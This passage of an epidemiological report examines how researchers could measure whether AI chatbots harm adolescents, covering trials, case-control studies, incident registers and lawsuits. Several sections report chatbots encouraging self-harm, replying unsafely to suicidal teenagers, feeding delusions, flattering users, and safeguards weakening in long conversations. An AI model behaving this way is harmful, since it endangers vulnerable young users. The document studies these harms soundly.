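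This leaves out the kind of use that Zhao and colleagues mostly studied. A second trial could test whether homework help itself replaces asking classmates by removing all AI during the summer holidays, when nobody's grades depend on it.

**What to measure.**

| Measure | Source | When |
|---|---|---|
| Use of every chatbot | Device logs and account exports | Throughout |
| Loneliness, mood and time with friends | The adolescent | Every evening for the first two weeks |
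| Sleep | A wristband | Throughout |
| Depression and anxiety | The adolescent, and separately a parent | At the start and after 2, 6 and 12 weeks |

The survey at 12 weeks would show whether any benefit lasts after participants regain access to the chatbot. Evening questions in the first few days would detect withdrawal, which a six-week average could hide.

The trial should pay everyone the same amount for answering the surveys, whichever group they are in, so that money doesn't keep one group in the trial while the other leaves. A small prize for complying is probably unavoidable, but it shouldn't be 14 times larger in one group than in the other.

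Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between two of the groups requires about 1,570 adolescents in each. Adjusting for baseline scores would cut this to about 800 if they correlate at 0.7 with later scores. Allowing for 15% dropout, researchers would then need to recruit roughly 2,800 adolescents across three groups. In the Pew survey, 12% of teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, so finding 2,800 of them would mean screening at least 23,000 teenagers, and more because some will decline to take part.

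## Estimating rare and severe harms

Most of the studies so far compared average scores, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 1,000 adolescents use a chatbot heavily, and it makes 995 of them slightly less depressed (by 0.02 SD) and the other five much more depressed (by 3 SD). The average improvement is (995 × 0.02 − 5 × 3)/1,000, or about 0.005 SD. A dose-response curve would look flat even though five adolescents had become seriously ill.

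Counting severe cases is of limited help. If 20 of the 1,000 would have been severely depressed anyway, five additional cases would raise the count to 25, but chance alone often produces a difference of five.

### The arithmetic of suicide

Roughly 10 in every 100,000 older American teenagers die by suicide each year, and the rate is lower for younger ones. At 10 per 100,000, a cohort of 100,000 adolescents that included 1,000 heavy chatbot users would have an expected 0.1 suicides a year among those users if heavy use didn't affect the risk, and 0.2 if it doubled the risk. In a given year, the study would probably record no suicides among heavy users in either case (the probability is 90% in the first and 82% in the second).

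To reliably detect a doubling in the risk of death, a study needs enough heavy users that about 12 would die even if heavy use had no effect, and about 24 if it doubled the risk. That requires following 120,000 heavy users for a year in a cohort of 12 million, which is more than half of all Americans aged 13 to 17.

Suicide attempts are far more common than suicide deaths. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which 9.5% of American high-school students reported an attempt. At that rate, about 95 of the 1,000 heavy users would report one, and the study could reliably detect a rise to about 122. This makes attempts a much more practical outcome for a cohort study. But a result for attempts may not hold for deaths, because most people who attempt suicide survive, and in the United States girls attempt it more often than boys but die of it less often.

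### Starting from the cases

A case-control study avoids following millions of people by starting with those who came to harm and looking back at their chatbot use.

1. Define the cases, such as everyone aged 13 to 17 in a country who died by suicide in a given year, or whom a hospital treated for self-harm.
2. For each case, pick several controls of the same age and sex from the same area.
3. Get chatbot records for both over the same dates, such as the 90 days before the case's death or injury.
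4. Compare the odds of heavy use in the two groups, adjusting for earlier depression and treatment.

In this invented example, heavy use doubles the risk:

| | Heavy users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 adolescents who died | 24 | 1,176 |
| 4,800 controls | 48 | 4,752 |

The odds ratio is (24 × 4,752)/(48 × 1,176) = 2.0, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.3. Because suicide is rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio. The study needs about as many deaths as the cohort would have produced, but the records of only 6,000 people instead of 12 million. A study of hospital-treated self-harm would find enough cases much sooner.

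No single organization holds all the data needed to estimate these harms. Coroners and death registries record deaths, hospitals record the patients they treat, and AI companies have the conversations. Linking these records would require legal permission and something that identifies the same person in each set, such as an email address.

Researchers also have to search equally hard for heavy chatbot use among cases and controls. A family that has lost a child may go through every message on the phone, while a control's parents have no reason to. If heavy use made no difference but researchers found all the heavy users among the cases and only half of those among the controls, the odds ratio would again be about 2. Even perfect records don't remove confounding by indication, because adolescents already in crisis are more likely to turn to a chatbot.

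### Comparing adolescents with themselves

Self-controlled designs include only people who had the event and compare each person's heavy-use weeks with their light-use weeks. Suppose hospitals treated 200 adolescents for self-harm once each during a year. Researchers obtain that year's device logs for all of them and classify each week as heavy or light before looking at when the self-harm happened. For simplicity, each adolescent has 10 heavy weeks and 42 light ones.

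| | Weeks in total | Self-harm events | Events per 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 2,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Light use | 8,400 | 140 | 17 |

The rate of self-harm is 1.8 times as high in a girl's heavy-use weeks as in her other weeks (confidence interval 1.3 to 2.4). Genes, family income and lasting loneliness can't explain this, since they are the same in both kinds of week. A breakup could explain it if it led to both a week of late-night conversations and self-harm. Researchers should also leave out weeks a girl spends in hospital, because she may have no phone and be under close supervision there.

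A study of deaths can't compare the weeks before and after the event, but a case-crossover study can compare the last week of each person's life with an earlier week. Suppose that, of 100 adolescents who died, 30 used a chatbot heavily only in the last week and 15 did so only in the earlier week. The odds ratio is 30/15 = 2 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.7). The other 55 don't affect the ratio because they used a chatbot heavily in both weeks or in neither.

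An increase in chatbot use in the last week could easily result from the crisis. Researchers can partly check this with device logs. If time spent on music apps doubled in the same week, the crisis probably changed how the teenager used the phone in general. Transcripts can show whether the teenager mentioned suicide before or after the chatbot said anything harmful.

A more informative study might include only adolescents who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and compare those who received a safe reply with those who received an unsafe one. All of them would already be at risk, which reduces confounding by indication. Chatbot replies are also generated partly at random, so some of the difference between them is due to chance. The comparison should match conversations by length, because safeguards can weaken in long sessions. Only the chatbot companies have enough transcripts to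 do this, and they would still need hospital records to learn what happened to the adolescents afterward.

Self-controlled studies can detect only harms that follow quickly. They would miss a boy whose risk rose gradually over two years of isolation.

### Incident registers

Medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects to find those too rare to show up in trials. A similar register for chatbots could work as follows:

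1. A regulator decides which events to include, such as a death, a hospital admission or a first episode of psychosis after heavy chatbot use.
2. Doctors, coroners, families and companies send in reports with the person's age, earlier illnesses, the product and model version, the dates and, where possible, the transcript.
3. Staff remove duplicates and look for patterns.
4. The regulator publishes the counts alongside the number of young users, which only the companies know.

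Suppose chatbot A has 3 million users under 18 and 30 reports of severe harm, while chatbot B has 500,000 such users and 10 reports. A has 10 reports per million users and B has 20, which would justify a closer look at B. But if doctors report 10% of incidents involving A and, after a news story, 20% of those involving B, both have a true rate of 100 incidents per million users.

A register would also include many cases that chatbots didn't cause. Roughly 20 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, and about three in ten of them use chatbots daily. At the suicide rate assumed above, about 600 daily users would die each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. A list of 50 such deaths therefore doesn't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. The list may also be incomplete, since in most cases nobody will have read the conversations.

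### What adolescents say chatbots have told them

A teenager who says that a chatbot encouraged self-harm is reporting an exposure. If the teenager later self-harms, there is a temporal association. The chatbot caused the self-harm only if the teenager would not have self-harmed without its encouragement.

In one of the largest surveys of such exposure, the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin questioned 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. News coverage and other researchers have described the survey's best-known result in different ways. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, 14.7% "were exposed to" self-harm messages and 13.0% to suicidal ones. Nagata and colleagues write in their review of adolescent studies that chatbots had encouraged 14.7% to self-harm. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S.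 Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* also uses the word "encouraged". Exposure is a much weaker claim, because it could include a role-play character talking about self-harm.

It is also unclear whether the percentages describe all the adolescents surveyed or only those who had used a chatbot, about 60% of the sample. The abstract suggests that 47.1% of all the adolescents had experienced at least one of the 13 risks in the survey, but *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives the same figure for chatbot users only. If the 14.7% also refers to users, it is about 9% of all the adolescents.

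Boys, heterosexual teenagers and 13-year-olds reported most kinds of harm more often than others did. Hinduja and Patchin call the result for sexual orientation counterintuitive, since earlier research found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. Boys were also more likely to use chatbots for friendship and romance, so they may have had more of the conversations in which these harms occur. Some respondents may also have been joking. If 3% of the sample ticked every alarming answer for fun, they would account for about a fifth of the 14.7%.

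Even if only a third of the 14.7% is real, that is far too many teenagers and justifies fixing the chatbots. But we can't tell from the survey how many adolescents harmed themselves as a result.

### What OpenAI has estimated

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. The figures cover all ages, so the number of adolescents is unknown.

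OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms from the automated classifier behind these figures, but it gives no error rates. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of users with real signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If 0.06% of all users show these signs, it will flag about 0.15% of users. A classifier that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would also flag 0.15% if the true share were 0.3%. The true number could therefore be 480,000 people a week or 2.4 million.

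Neither number would measure harm. In the survey that McBain and colleagues cite, a fifth of American high-school pupils had considered attempting suicide, so any chatbot with millions of teenage users will receive messages about suicide. The harm depends on how the chatbot replies and how that reply affects the user. OpenAI estimates that an update cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after. The update would have spared 78,000 people a week a bad reply if one in ten of the 1.2 million users had been getting one, but only 7,800 if the rate had been one in a hundred.

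### Case reports

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes 35 "clinical cases" in which symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. The number is misleading because the 35 are publications, not patients. They include opinion articles and a survey of 1,004 Chinese students. One publication covers 38 patients of a psychiatric service, and another covers 36 cases from news reports.

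Most of the adolescents in these reports had other risk factors. One case series covers three people with autism, two of them boys aged 17 and 14. The 14-year-old became intensely attached to a chatbot and died by suicide. In the psychiatric service, where the median age was 28, doctors recorded delusions, suicidality, eating disorders and other problems. Because nobody had systematically recorded how much these patients used chatbots, the series can't provide even a crude dose-response curve.

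The report on a 26-year-old woman comes closest to showing that chatbot use caused the harm. Her delusions began after she spent about two sleepless nights in intense conversation with GPT-4o, and they returned when she was using AI again. In drug safety, when a side effect returns after a patient restarts a drug, that is a strong clue that the drug caused it. But the woman had stopped taking her antipsychotic medication before the relapse, and lack of sleep and stimulants may have contributed to the first episode.

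Reviewers mostly agree that this evidence establishes little. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewed 119 articles and described individual cases and untested allegations as "neither population-representative nor causal". Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no study that had followed young people to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk. Nearly all the research tests chatbots with messages written by researchers.

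### Lawsuits over adolescent deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports that they settled five cases in four states on confidential terms. A settlement is not a ruling on whether a chatbot caused a death. (Setzer may also be the 14-year-old in the case series, so anyone adding up lawsuits, news stories and case reports could count the same death three times.)

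The cases against OpenAI are ongoing. The best known concerns the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. OpenAI denies that its products were responsible (Fortune, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints against the company in two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. A California court proceeding now coordinates 33 private lawsuits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026).

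One lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that filed the suit, accuses OpenAI of negligence. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT, and that the conversations convinced Mathias that someone with his character would suffer. A transcript can show this kind of influence in far more detail than any survey. But to learn whether such conversations raise the risk of suicide, researchers would also need transcripts from similar teenagers who are alive.

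The outcome of these lawsuits may provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT caused harm. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and they could win on that accusation without showing that ChatGPT raised anyone's risk. The lawsuits could still help researchers if they make complete transcripts and internal safety data public.

### What share of deaths would chatbots explain?

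The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that wouldn't have happened without the exposure. If p is the share of people exposed and RR is the risk ratio, then:

PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

With 1% heavy users and a doubled risk, the share of deaths attributable to heavy use is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. In the cohort of 12 million, there would be 24 deaths among the 120,000 heavy users and 1,188 among the rest. Without the extra risk, the heavy users would have had 12 deaths, so heavy use accounts for 12 of the 1,212 deaths.

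A small increase in risk that affects many people can cause more total harm than a large increase that affects few. If 12% of adolescents used chatbots for emotional support and this raised their risk of a severe harm by only 20%, that use would account for 2.3% of all cases among adolescents.

The formula assumes that RR measures an effect. Suppose instead that heavy use has no effect on suicide, but that 30% of heavy users are seriously depressed, compared with 10% of other adolescents. If the yearly suicide rate is 55 per 100,000 among seriously depressed adolescents and 5 per 100,000 among the rest, then:

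- heavy users have a rate of 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 5 = 20 per 100,000
- others have a rate of 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5 = 10 per 100,000

The risk ratio is again 2, and the formula again attributes 12 deaths to heavy use, but ending heavy use would prevent none of them. Multiplying a confounded risk ratio by the number of users gives a precise-looking death toll that doesn't measure how many deaths heavy use causes.

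Even if the fraction is correct, we can't use it to identify which half of the 24 heavy users died because of their use. It also depends on the assumption that users would not replace the chatbot with something equally harmful, such as a forum where members encourage each other to self-harm.

### Counting the crises in which a chatbot helped

The same calculation has to include adolescents whom a chatbot steered towards help. They are harder to find, because a suicide attempt that didn't happen produces no hospital record or lawsuit.

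So far the evidence for such benefits is self-reported. Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* mentions a Stanford study of adult students who used Replika, 3% of whom felt that it had directly helped them avoid suicide. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, adolescents who self-injure described ChatGPT as helpful, and one found it particularly so "when you have nobody else to talk to". In RAND's survey, 91.7% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found the advice helpful, though AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) notes that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

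Like the 14.7% figure, these reports don't establish causation. A student who credits Replika with saving their life might have survived without it, just as a teenager who received a harmful message might have self-harmed anyway. Accepting one kind of report as proof while dismissing the other would be inconsistent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 adolescents tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and 2% of them would normally attempt suicide in the next month. The chatbot replies badly to 10,000, which raises their risk to 3% and causes 100 extra attempts. It persuades another 5,000 to tell a parent, which lowers their risk to 1% and prevents 50 attempts. The net effect is 50 more attempts. If it had persuaded 20,000 to tell a parent, it would have prevented 200 attempts, and the net effect would have been 100 fewer. In either case, an incident register could list up to 300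 attempts that followed a bad reply, 200 of which would have happened anyway, and none of the attempts that the chatbot prevented. A case-control study could in principle distinguish these two cases, because it measures the net effect.

Showing a hotline number shouldn't count as a benefit in itself. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that chatbots should instead connect users with support that has been shown to work.

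Researchers could test this idea with a randomised trial, since both versions of the chatbot would be designed to help. When a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts, both versions would give a hotline number, and the second would also offer to help write a message to an adult the teenager trusts. The main outcome would be whether the teenager contacted anyone within a week. If the second version raised the share of teenagers who did so from 5% to 8%, a trial with about 1,050 adolescents in each group could detect the difference.
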